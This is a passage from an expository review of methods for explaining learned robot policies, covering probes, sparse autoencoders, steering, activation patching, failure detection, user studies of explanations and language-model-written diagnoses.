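Blind walking robots make a good test case because they have to infer the terrain from their own movements. Radosavovic, Kamat and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Humanoid Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, recorded the activity of the last hidden layer of such a robot's policy on six terrains. Plotted in two dimensions, the recordings formed six clear clusters, one for each terrain, although the training had included no terrain labels. But a robot also moves differently on each surface. On sand, for instance, this one applied more torque than on a hard trail to reach the same hip positions. The clusters may therefore reflect how the robot was moving as much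 as which terrain it was on.

*SleepWalking*, from August 2026, looks at the ground more directly. Its researchers trained a blind humanoid by reinforcement learning and gave the network a second task, which was to predict the robot's next velocity, its next sensor readings without noise, and a height map of the nearby ground. The training minimises

L = L_RL + λ ‖W(y − ŷ)‖²

where L_RL is the usual reinforcement learning loss, y holds the true values from the simulator, ŷ holds the predictions, and W puts them on a common scale. The policy never receives the predictions as input, and the robot walks without the branch that makes them. In simulation, though, the branch shows what the robot's memory contains.

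The researchers used it to follow the robot's first contact with a staircase that the robot couldn't see and that rose at about 17°. When the foot hit the first step, the reconstructed slope jumped to 10°. About 0.4 seconds later it overshot to more than 28°. It moved back towards the true slope once the robot had a foot on the first step, a second after the collision. If the policy relied on this estimate, the true slope would be a poor explanation of a movement made during the overshoot.

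Probes then measured how much of this information reached the layer just before the action. The table gives R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

| | True value | Network's own reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Forward slope of the ground | 0.66 | 0.93 |
| Height map of the ground | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| Robot's linear velocity | 0.76 | 0.88 |
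| Joint velocities | 0.50 | 0.68 |

Both the body and the surroundings can be decoded from this layer, which matches the network's own estimates better than the true values. This is consistent with the policy acting on those estimates.

Being able to read the slope from the network doesn't prove that the policy uses it. The extra prediction task was designed to put this information into the network, so we would expect to find it in the shared layers. The result in the last two layers before the action is more interesting because they weren't directly trained on that task, but information can pass through layers that don't use it. The researchers didn't test whether removing the slope information from the network changed the robot's steps. When they retrained the policy without the extra predictions, it progressed less far on difficult terrain. This shows that the extra task helps the robot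 learn, but not that any particular step depended on the estimated slope.

### A controller with separate codes

A designer can avoid much of this searching by giving the policy separate inputs for body and surroundings. Ren, Zhu and Xiong (2026), in *LOAD*, did so for a four-legged Go2 robot that crosses narrow beams with an unknown load in a basket on its back. Leaving out the gait clock and the speed command, its policy is

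a = π(o, θ̂, z_dyn, z_ter)

Here o is the robot's current body readings and z_ter is a code for the terrain. The ten numbers in θ̂ are estimates of how the basket and load have changed the torso's mass, centre of mass and resistance to rotation. The six numbers in z_dyn summarise other information from the robot's recent movements that helps it walk.

The estimator of θ̂ learns from the true values in simulation, and policy training can't alter it. Its ten numbers keep their physical meaning as a result, unlike the eight in Rapid Motor Adaptation, which only had to lead to good actions.

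With this design, researchers can change one code and hold the others fixed to test whether the body or the surroundings affected an action. They don't have to search the network for the numbers to change. A θ̂ of zero represents the bare robot, with no basket. If setting θ̂ to zero changes the robot's next step, the self-model explanation "it stepped this way because it registered a load" has passed a test. Replacing z_ter with the code for a wider beam tests the environment-based explanation in the same way.

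The paper doesn't report such swaps. It compares six policies that all use a height map of the beam but differ in their other inputs. With 8 kg on one side of the robot and a beam 8 cm wide, the policy with neither θ̂ nor z_dyn crossed in 41.7% of trials. Adding θ̂ alone raised this to 62.0%, adding z_dyn alone to 91.7%, and adding both to 95.3%.

These figures show that the division is imperfect. A policy with only z_dyn copes well with an 8 kg load, so z_dyn probably contains a good deal of information about the load. Setting θ̂ to zero would then leave the policy with two codes that contradict each other, and a small change in the action wouldn't show that the load was unimportant. The terrain code also contains information about the body. On the real robot, it combines depth-camera images with body readings so that the robot can remember the part of the beam that has passed out of view.

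The real robot did benefit from the named estimate. It crossed a 15 cm beam with up to 9 kg on one side, compared with 6 kg for the version with only z_dyn. On a 10 cm beam, the maximum loads were 6 kg and 0 kg, respectively.

The estimate can still be wrong. In simulation, it quickly found the sideways shift in the centre of mass, but it overestimated the mass, and its errors grew for loads above the 8 kg training maximum.

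### Phases in a runner's stride

The robots so far have had to deal with changing ground or loads. Yasui, Matsuki and Sato (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Phase Structures and Branching Logic in Locomotion Policies*, studied HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner whose 17 inputs all describe its own posture and motion. They took 5,000 moments from its runs, placed similar states close together on a two-dimensional map, and grouped them into clusters. To choose the number of clusters, they minimised the uncertainty about which cluster comes next:

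H = − Σ_i p(i) Σ_j p(j | i) log p(j | i)

Here p(i) is the share of moments in cluster i, and p(j | i) is the chance that cluster j follows it. The best number of clusters was ten, and they look like phases of a stride, such as landing on the front leg or pushing off into the air. Nine of the clusters each had one successor that followed more than 70% of the time. The exception was phase 5, in which the runner rises into the air. Of its 546 moments, 276 led straight back to the start of the cycle and 244 led into a longer cycle with an extra landing and jump.

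To explain the fork, Yasui and colleagues fitted a readable surrogate that adds up a separate contribution from each input. The body's pitching speed contributed much more to the joint commands before the longer cycle than before the short one. A plausible explanation is that the runner makes the extra jump when it is tipping backwards too fast. That reason lies in the body, and an average over the whole run would probably hide it.

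The evidence for this is indirect. The clusters come from the states the runner passed through, not from the numbers inside its network, so the phases could reflect the mechanics of a two-legged body as much as the policy. The surrogates are also imperfect, with an R² between 0.61 and 0.90. A better test would be to change the pitching speed in phase 5 and see which cycle follows.

### Splitting a layer into features

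Most recent work of this kind is on vision-language-action policies. These learn largely by imitating recorded demonstrations, with no reward to maximise, so they provide evidence about learned robot policies in general, not reinforcement learning in particular.

Probes require researchers to decide in advance what to look for. A *sparse autoencoder* instead divides a layer into *features* without labels, and people name the features afterwards. It is needed because a layer represents more quantities than it has numbers, so each number mixes parts of several. The autoencoder rebuilds the layer's output x from a long list of directions u_i, each with a strength α_i that is zero or positive:

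x̂ = c + Σ_i α_i u_i

Training adjusts the directions, the constant c and the rule that calculates the strengths, so as to minimise

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i α_i

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction and the second penalises using many features, with λ setting the balance. Suppose a layer has two numbers and the autoencoder has the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can rebuild the vector (0.6, 0.8) exactly from the first two directions, with strengths of 0.6 and 0.8, or from the third alone, with a strength of 1. The second term is 1.4λ in the first case and λ in the second, so training favours the single feature.

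### A misjudged bowl or a hasty grip

MIND, a method Ahmed and colleagues published in November 2026, uses such features to explain failures. If a robot arm closes its gripper just short of a bowl, an observer can see the mistake but can't tell whether the policy located the bowl incorrectly or triggered the grip too early.

MIND distinguishes *state concepts*, such as "gripper near bowl", from *decision concepts*, such as "gripper closing next". If the closing feature is on while the near-bowl feature is off, MIND reports an early decision to close. If the near-bowl feature were on while the gripper was still several centimetres away, a misjudged position would be the better explanation.

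This division doesn't match the one between environment and self. "Gripper near bowl" is about both the arm and the bowl, so a mistake about either could turn the feature on. Other state concepts, such as the motion of the robot's arm or the identity of an object in an image patch, are clearly about either the robot or its environment.

A program chooses the names from a fixed list. A feature gets a name if the concept is true at least 90% of the times the feature fires, and if the feature fires in at least 5% of the cases where the concept is true. The name must then meet the same thresholds on new attempts. In one policy, OpenVLA, the autoencoder split a layer of 4,096 numbers into 16,384 features, of which about 50 were active at a time. Names still met these thresholds from new starting positions and on a task absent from the autoencoder's training data. No individual neurons qualified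 for a name.

Under the 5% rule, a feature can be labeled "near bowl" even if it is inactive 95% of the time that the gripper is near the bowl, so its inactivity is weak evidence that the policy hadn't registered the bowl. MIND reduces this problem by combining all the features with the same name and tracking them over time, but the diagnosis of an early grip still depends on the near-bowl features being inactive.

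To detect failures, MIND records whether each named feature is on, how much of the recent past it has been on, and how often it switches. A weighted sum of these records, z_j, gives a failure score s, which divides exactly into contributions:

s − s̄ = Σ_j w_j (z_j − z̄_j)

The bars mark averages over successful attempts. In one failed attempt to pick up a bowl with OpenVLA, the alarm came 32 steps after the attempt had gone wrong. The decision to close the gripper contributed 30% of the evidence, and the inactivity of features that are normally always active contributed 32%.

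On π0.5, another vision-language-action policy, a detector using the named features identified simulated failures with an AUROC of 0.991, against 0.988 for one using the full activation. With 77 failures and 88 successes, that difference is too small to favor either detector. At the chosen alarm thresholds, the named-feature detector caught 99% of failures and raised false alarms in 3% of successful attempts, compared with 95% and 6% for the full-activation detector. So giving the detector readable inputs didn't reduce its accuracy. However, the detector that scored 0.991 was built on decision trees, so the exact division into contributions doesn't apply to it.

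Detecting a failure was much easier than explaining it. A language model wrote a short diagnosis from each record, and on OpenVLA 85 to 89% of its answers about the attempt matched the record. But the type of failure it named agreed with the simulator in only 15 of 48 cases, about as often as a mechanical rule applied to the same record. The errors probably arose because the record's list of named features lacks the concepts needed to tell the failures apart.

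Results were weaker still on a physical arm running π0.5, which failed in 11 of 19 attempts to put a pot and its lid on a stove and in 14 of 22 attempts to stack cups. The main detector scored 0.70 on the stove task and 0.60 on the cups, neither clearly better than chance. The best of several detectors specified beforehand reached 0.84 on the stove task, where it caught 8 of the 11 failures and raised one false alarm in 8 successes, but choosing the best of several inflates this score. The written diagnosis was right about three of the eight stove failures that could be checked. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the weaker results to short recordings, since an operator stopped each failing attempt after about two seconds. Results from smaller samples of simulated attempts support this explanation.

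### Turning features up

A feature's name describes when the feature is active. To test what the feature does, Ahmed and colleagues *steered* the policy, holding one feature at 1.5 times its highest recorded value while the simulated arm moved. In OpenVLA, this worked for 12 of 14 motion concepts, raising the share of steps in the named direction from at most 25% to at least 92%. Steering other features or random directions made little difference. All 14 concepts were movements or turns of the arm, so the test didn't cover state concepts or closing the gripper, which is the decision that matters in the bowl example.

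In π0.5, steering moved the arm the wrong way. One feature fired almost exclusively when the arm was about to move in the +x direction, but holding it high reduced such steps from 36% to 6%. Probes trained with labels also pointed the wrong way, so the autoencoder wasn't the cause. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the feature still identifies the quantity through which the policy acts. They may be right, but the feature predicts forward movement without causing it. It would be false to say "the arm moved forward because this feature was on", since the feature pushes the arm backwards.

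In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (May 2026), Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues use the robot's behaviour to choose which features to test. Their program finds the turning points in the path of the robot's hand, groups similar ones into events such as a grasp or a release, and ranks features by how sharply they change at those moments. The researchers then switch off the top features one at a time, leaving the rest of the layer unchanged.

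| Success rate after switching off one feature | OpenVLA | π0.5 action expert |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 68.0% | 96.4% |
| Features that change at events | 48.8% | 0–15.2% |
| Features that are most active throughout the task | 63.5% | 0–0.2% |
| Random features | 68.7% | 73.0–95.7% |

In OpenVLA, the timing of features helped identify which ones matter. In π0.5, the *action expert*, which generates movements, collapsed when almost any highly ranked feature was missing, so the collapse is weak evidence of what a particular feature means. Switching off single features in the part that processes images and text had little effect.

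Gentler changes were more informative. Turning up one action-expert feature by half made the simulated arm lift a bowl 6.1 cm higher on average, and turning up another in a different task added 7.2 cm, with every attempt still succeeding. The first feature came from the random sample rather than the ranking. When a physical arm was told to approach chips of a certain colour, suppressing features in the action expert's last layer left the hand further from the right chips. Jin and colleagues accept that it is still unclear what individual features mean, and that many seem to belong to movements shared by several tasks.

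They also found that an autoencoder can reconstruct a layer's activations almost perfectly and still lose information the robot needs. At one layer of OpenVLA, the reconstruction explained 99.9% of the variation, but the robot failed every attempt when the reconstruction replaced the original activations. Monitoring a robot with MIND doesn't cause such failures because it leaves the activations unchanged, but MIND's named features could still miss a small signal that determines the action.

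### Recorded movements in a new scene

Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, use a cruder method on five vision-language-action policies and one policy without language. They record a policy's activations during one task, then patch them in, step by step, while the robot faces a different scene and instruction. The robot should look for the cup in the new scene if the activations encode the goal of picking it up, but go to the cup's position in the original scene if they encode a movement to a certain place.

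π0.5 followed the recorded task in 99.6% of 1,968 simulated episodes. The rate was 52.1% for SmolVLA and 57.0% for GR00T N1.5, so the effect depends heavily on the design of the policy. On a physical arm running π0.5, the patched activations made the robot perform the recorded task in 26 of 26 attempts in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other. When the researchers moved the object 10 to 15 cm, the arm still reached for its old position in all 50 attempts, closing on empty air or on the wrong block.

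Grant and colleagues think this is why such policies often fail when someone moves an object by a few centimetres. It would also undermine many environment-based explanations. For example, "It reached there because the bowl was there" would be false if the arm goes to the same spot without the bowl.

The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that the action expert's late layers seem to contain instructions for reaching particular places, while earlier layers can still use the scene to choose the place. The researchers replaced the activations in the last two of the expert's 18 layers at every step, which left the new scene little chance to influence the movement. Without this replacement, the physical arm went to the moved object.

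The written instruction is a clearer example of information that policies contain but often don't use. Probes identified the type of instruction with over 99% accuracy in every policy that uses language. Yet on one set of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 96% of the time with no instruction, compared with 100% with the correct one. When π0.5 was told *not* to do a task, it did the task in 29 of 30 attempts. It did need instructions elsewhere, mainly when the scene allowed several goals.

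A small internal change can also have a large effect. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) swapped direction words such as "left" and "right" in the instructions given to GR00T N1.7. Of all the changes they tried, these swaps had some of the largest effects on the predicted action, but they hardly altered the overall pattern of activations. Someone comparing those patterns to find the reason for a movement could easily miss it.

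### General or memorised

If a feature named "gripper near bowl" fires only in the kitchen where the robot trained, it can't explain much of what the robot does in another kitchen. Swann and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders to π0.5 and OpenVLA in March 2026 and concluded that most features are memorised, meaning that they fire in a narrow set of episodes or scenes. They classed at most 10% of features as general, and fewer than 0.5% on OpenVLA.

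Such classifications are based on how features fire. *Beyond Task Success* (2026), for example, first measures the share of episodes in which a feature fires, how often it turns on, how long it stays on and how strongly it fires. People classify a sample of features, and a program learns to classify the rest.

Ahmed and colleagues object that the result depends on how one builds the autoencoder. Swann and colleagues averaged the activations for all parts of the image, the instruction and the coming action into one vector before fitting the autoencoder, whereas MIND keeps the parts separate. Averaging can destroy information. When Grant and colleagues replaced activations in π0.5 with an autoencoder's output, the success rate was 3% with an autoencoder fitted to averages and 81% with one that kept the parts separate. SmolVLA, however, did equally well with either.

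MIND's names also held up in a reasonable test on π0.5, with objects moved by up to about 12 cm and rotated by up to 45°. This makes it unlikely that every feature is tied to one exact arrangement of objects.

But the two sides are partly counting different things. On OpenVLA, between 28 and 59 of the 16,384 features kept their names from new starting positions, depending on the set of tasks. That is fewer than one in two hundred. Many of the others may be general features that MIND's list had no name for, or they may be memorised, as Swann and colleagues believe. Ahmed and colleagues could have tested their objection by fitting MIND's autoencoder to averaged activations and counting again, but they report no such comparison. Their evidence shows that some general features exist, but leaves open whether most of what these policies learn is tied to the scenes in which they learned it.

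## Testing whether an explanation is true and useful

A feature can keep the same label in a new scene but have no effect on what the robot does there. An explanation that cites this feature would then be false, however sensible it sounds. Researchers have to test the robot to find out whether a stated reason produced an action. They also have to test whether the explanation is useful, by checking whether people predict or handle the robot better after hearing it.

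An explanation can pass one of these tests and fail the other. Suppose the delivery robot that takes the detour whenever the yard lamps are on makes 100 trips:

| | Lamps on | Lamps off |
|---|---|---|
| Wet ramp | 25 | 5 |
| Dry ramp | 5 | 65 |

Someone who knows nothing about the robot and always predicts that it will take the ramp is right on 70 of 100 trips. Someone who is told that the robot avoids wet ramps is right on 90. The explanation is false, but it would do well in a user study. On five of the ten trips predicted wrongly, the robot drives up a wet ramp and may drop the parcel.

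### Changing the scene

To test an environment-based explanation, a tester changes only the feature it names and runs the robot again. If the explanation for a detour is that the ramp was wet, the tester dries the ramp and keeps the parcel, time of day and lighting the same. If the robot still takes the detour, the water wasn't the reason.

One rerun is weak evidence, because many policies are partly random. If a robot chose between the ramp and the detour by tossing a coin at the gate, a single rerun would appear to confirm the explanation half the time. The chance that it would take the detour on all five of five wet runs and the ramp on all five of five dry runs is only 1 in 1,024.

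Drying the ramp may also change what the robot sees. If a person with a mop is still in view, the robot may be responding to the person. A good control is to have the same person stand there without mopping. Predicting a specific result also helps. More results would contradict "on a dry ramp it would have commanded 0.7 m/s" than "it would have gone faster", so the first prediction is more convincing if it is correct.

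Singh and colleagues' study of reverse-world-model pictures tested whether the explanations were useful, but not whether they were true.

### Changing the robot or only its self-model

Suppose a four-legged robot climbs a dry ramp at 0.7 m/s instead of 1.0, and the explanation is that its self-model registered a load. The obvious test is to change the body by removing the load. Locking the knee joint could test an explanation about a weak knee.

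Changing the robot's body changes several things at once. A load, for example, presses on the legs, alters the torque readings and, if the self-model is working, raises the robot's estimate of its own weight. The legs may also move more slowly under the same command, so experimenters should record the command as well as the speed. Even if the command changes, the policy may have responded directly to the torque readings rather than to the weight estimate.

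A sharper test leaves the body alone and overwrites the estimate. The explanation cites the estimate, and now nothing else has changed. Combining both tests gives four situations, and the commands (in m/s) show what the policy responds to:

| The policy responds to | No load, none registered | No load, one registered | Load, none registered | Load, one registered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The estimate | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
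| The load, through other readings | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Both | 1.0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.7 |
| Neither | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Adding or removing a real load and letting the estimate update covers only the first and last columns. The top three rows are identical in those columns, so this test can't distinguish a policy that uses its self-model from one that ignores it.

If the speed command changes with the self-model's estimate, the self-model explanation is true, and an engineer can expect a wrong estimate to cause a wrong speed. If the command responds to the load through other readings, "the load slowed it down" is true, but the self-model did not contribute, and correcting the estimate would not change the speed. If both affect the command, the explanation is incomplete. If neither does, the cause is something else, perhaps in the surroundings.

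The test doesn't work on a policy that only trained inside a self-model, which needs retraining in a changed one instead.

The command might also become erratic, for example by jumping to 1.6 m/s, because the overwritten estimate contradicts the joint readings. That would neither confirm nor refute the explanation. It is safer to start with small changes and check whether the command shifts steadily with the estimate. Even a steady response can be surprising, as when steering a feature in π0.5 moved the arm the opposite way.

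The test requires a self-model that someone can edit. Chen and Tan's comparison of two sets of joint axes came close to such a test, and Ren, Zhu and Xiong's beam-crossing controller would allow one. In an ordinary network, researchers would have to find the numbers that encode the load before they could edit them.

### When a contrast helps

Balali, Hudspeth and colleagues use a demanding test of usefulness. They ask people to predict when a robot will fail, then to give the reason and suggest a fix. The last two questions can expose a false explanation that produces good predictions. For example, someone who believes the delivery robot avoids water would suggest mopping the ramp, which wouldn't help while the lamps are on.

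In their study of contrastive explanations, Narayanan and colleagues measured only how well participants could predict moves, but they made sure the explanations were accurate. They generated rules for moving through a maze and turned them into decision trees that matched the rules in at least 99% of the squares they sampled. Participants looked at a tree and predicted the next move from a marked square.

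A complete tree always gave the agent's move. A contrastive tree gave it only where it differed from the move of a player called Alice, and otherwise the endpoint was labelled "same as Alice". Participants had memorised Alice's rule: head for the middle of the maze, and stay put if something blocks the way. Small trees had four or five endpoints, and large ones had nine or ten.

| Size of the two trees | Correct with complete | Correct with contrastive | Faster |
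|---|---|---|---|
| Both small | 86% | 80% | No clear difference |
| Complete small, contrastive large | 83% | 72% | Complete |
| Complete large, contrastive small | 84% | 92% | No clear difference |
| Both large | 90% | 80% | Complete |

None of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant. Participants also found small complete trees easier than contrastive trees of any size, probably because "same as Alice" requires the reader to recall and apply a second rule. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that contrastive explanations would do better when the complete ones are too long to follow, but they didn't test any that long.

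The results may not apply to everyone, because the study excluded the 36 of 87 recruits who failed the practice questions. More importantly, the contrastive trees showed where the agent differed from Alice but not why. "Unlike Alice, it turns left here" doesn't answer "Why left rather than up?", so the study is only weak evidence against contrastive reasons such as "the ramp was wet".

### Explanations over time

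Someone who knows the robot's next move may still not know what it is trying to achieve. Towers (2025), in *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents' Decision-Making*, approaches this by splitting an action-value into the rewards the agent expects at each future step:

Q(s, a) = E[r₁] + γ E[r₂] + γ² E[r₃] + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after, and so on. Towers proves that the parts add up to the ordinary action-value and trains agents to output them separately, for instance for the next 40 steps. In the submarine game Seaquest, comparing "fire" with "do nothing" showed a brief gain for firing, then an equally brief loss, after which the two forecasts converged. Firing brought the reward sooner but made no lasting difference, which a single action-value for each option couldn't have shown.

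Towers also developed a method that needs no change to the agent. It finds a similar moment in the agent's past and plays a video of what the agent did next.

*A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) tested both methods on 100 people. The researchers trained agents to play Ms. Pac-Man, each with one of four goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life quickly. Participants saw a moment from the game with an explanation and had to identify the agent's goal. The researchers knew the right answer because they had chosen each agent's reward. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

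| Explanation | Correct | Self-rated understanding (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar moment | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Chart and summary of expected rewards | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Heat map of the image | 22.5% | 3.23 |

People thought they understood the description of the next action almost as well as the video, but they identified far fewer goals from the description. Of their 48 "very confident" answers based on the description, 10 were right. Confidence predicted accuracy better with the video, where accuracy rose from 31% for "unconfident" answers to 60% for "very confident" ones, although four of the five "very unconfident" answers were also right.

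The reward charts did well for only one goal. About half the time, participants identified the agent whose goal was to lose a life, probably because it was the only one with negative rewards. They identified the other three goals about 30% of the time. Towers says users preferred the temporal explanations, but participants gave the reward charts the lowest average rating on all three overall questions.

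The heat maps misled people. For every goal, the most common answer was wrong, so people were reading the maps in a consistent way that didn't match the agent's goal.

The video's success is hard to interpret because the study had no group that watched ordinary footage. A video of an agent chasing ghosts shows its goal directly, so any clip of the agent playing might have worked as well as one from a similar moment. Recognising the goal also doesn't explain why the agent turned left, since several moves may serve the same goal.

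### Following a robot and understanding it

People who understand a robot should follow its good advice and reject its bad advice. *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* (Gurney, Pynadath and Wang, 2023) describes an experiment in which participants searched 45 locations with a simulated robot. The robot entered each location first and recommended whether to put on protective gear. Participants who entered a dangerous location without gear died in the game, but putting it on took time.

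One group received only the robot's recommendation. A second group also received the reason for it, such as that a sensor had detected dangerous chemicals. A third group received both, along with what the robot had learned, for example that its last estimate was wrong and what it would recommend if it got the same readings again. The chemicals are an environment-based reason, while the third group's extra message is about the robot's own future behaviour, so the study comes close to testing what a self-model explanation adds.

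The third group followed the robot's advice significantly more often than either of the others and made significantly more correct choices. The difference in compliance seemed to come mainly from advice to leave the gear off. But the third group also received more text, so the content of the extra message may not have been what helped.

It is also unclear whether these participants understood the robot better. The robot was wrong at only five of the 45 locations, so someone who always obeyed it would have made 40 correct choices, compared with an average of about 29. Almost anything that made people obey more often would have improved their results. A better sign of understanding would be if people obeyed more often at the 40 locations where the robot was right and less often at the five where it was wrong.

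An earlier experiment with a similar task provides somewhat better evidence. Some participants worked with a robot whose faulty camera made it wrong about 20% of the time. With this robot, better explanations were associated with better decisions. A person who hears what each sensor detected may notice that the camera keeps missing things.

Asking people what they think of the robot is a poor substitute for such tests. Gurney and colleagues found that people who made more correct choices later rated the robot as more benevolent, even after controlling for which version they worked with and how often they followed it. In the 45-location experiment, ten more correct choices were associated with a rating about one point higher on a seven-point scale, although the robot made the same mistakes for everyone.

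*Comparing Psychometric and Behavioral Predictors of Compliance During Human-AI Interactions* (Gurney, Pynadath and Wang, 2023) found that a questionnaire about how readily people trust others was no better at predicting what they would do. In the same experiment, each extra point on the questionnaire went with about 5 percentage points *less* compliance, and in two others the score predicted nothing useful. Participants who followed the robot's advice right after its first mistake later complied about 19 percentage points more often than those who didn't. That early choice predicts compliance better than the questionnaire does, but it still doesn't show whether people were right to comply.

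### Explanations worded by language models

A language model can describe a correct number falsely. Towers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, summarise the reward charts to make them easier to read. In one example from Breakout, the agent's highest expected reward was 0.27. The instructions explained that this number was the probability of breaking a brick, but GPT-4o wrote that the agent was likely to break one "with a high level of confidence".

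The model may also rely on what it learned in training about a familiar task instead of the events it is asked to explain. Suntharamoorthy, Betten and colleagues tested this in *Do LLMs Explain or Remember?*, presented in August 2026, using failures by trained agents in Frozen Lake and Lunar Lander, two standard exercises that appear all over the internet. They gave GPT-5, Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-R1 a record of each failure and asked for the cause. For Lunar Lander, the record listed the last 50 or so states, actions and rewards.

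The researchers then disguised the 44 Lunar Lander failures by removing the name and reversing the way the prompt presented the state. GPT-5 and Llama 3.2 explained the disguised failures less correctly, though their scores for qualities such as helpfulness and conciseness stayed similar or rose. The drop in correctness fits the idea that these two models had relied partly on memory. DeepSeek-R1's explanations improved on every measure, including correctness.

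The evidence is suggestive at best. The differences were modest, and GPT-5 judged all the explanations, including its own. One researcher checked its judgments and found them mostly reliable. The disguise also removed useful information, because a reader who knows the numbers describe a spacecraft can interpret them better. A cleaner test would keep the name and change the physics, for instance by weakening one engine, and check whether the model's explanation reflects the change or is the usual one. All three models are more than a year old, so newer ones may behave differently.

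Suppose a robot reports, "I slipped because the floor was wet." A language model could write this sentence without any evidence of water, because wet floors are a common cause of slipping. A researcher can test the model by giving it the record of a slip caused by worn feet on a dry floor. If the model still gives water as the cause, its explanation of the first slip is very weak evidence that the floor was wet.

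Even a correct answer would explain only why the robot slipped. The models in this study were given a record of what the agent did, but not the numbers inside its policy. That record may show that the robot slid on water at 0.7 m/s, but not why the policy produced that speed.

### Blaming the last visible step

A robot's failure often becomes visible long after the mistake that caused it. In *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (November 2026), Chen, Zhu and colleagues studied coding agents, language models that write a robot's control program, watch it run in simulation and revise it. The agents face the same problem of deciding what went wrong, although their programs are not policies trained by reinforcement learning.

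In one task, the robot had to hang a wrench on a hook. Agents that received one report per attempt repeatedly attributed the failure to the final reaching movement and rewrote that part of the program, but the actual cause was an earlier wrong estimate of where the wrench's ring was. The researchers compared one report per attempt with reports on every motion and on every *skill*, a meaningful step such as locating the wrench or grasping it.

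| Success in new scenes | Hanging a tool | Meshing gears | Packing syringes | All five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report per attempt | 7% | 10% | 90% | 25% |
| A report on each motion | 45% | 80% | 55% | 36% |
| A report on each skill | 90% | 70% | 50% | 52% |

Reports on each motion left out steps in which nothing moved, such as estimating the ring's position. Reports on each skill included them, so the agents could trace the miss to its source.

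Each revision was also a rough intervention test. If the reaching movement had been the cause, repairing it should have helped. The test is rough because an agent can identify the right cause and still write a bad repair.

More detail isn't always better. When a syringe ended up lying across the container's opening, the final scene already showed what was wrong, and agents did best with a single report. The wording of the reports also mattered. Agents succeeded at hanging the tool 25% of the time when the reports gave positions as coordinates in the room, 63% when they described objects' positions relative to one another, and 90% when they also marked the important parts of each object. The agents could have worked out the relative positions from the coordinates, but they often failed to do so.

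A model's skill at writing a first program was also a poor predictor of its skill at diagnosing a failure. In a separate comparison, two rounds of the same kind of feedback raised the success rate of Claude Opus 5 at its highest effort setting from 45% to 74%, and that of GPT-6 Astra from 43% to 48%.

"I slipped because the floor was wet" also gives the last visible step as the cause. Suppose the robot was carrying a load that its self-model did not include, so it crossed the wet floor at 0.4 m/s instead of 0.3 and slipped. Drying the floor and rerunning the robot would prevent the slip, which seems to confirm the explanation. But correcting the load estimate and leaving the floor wet might also prevent it. An engineer who tries only the first test will work on keeping the floor dry and leave the load estimate uncorrected, so the robot may slip again the next time it carries an undetected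 load across a wet floor.
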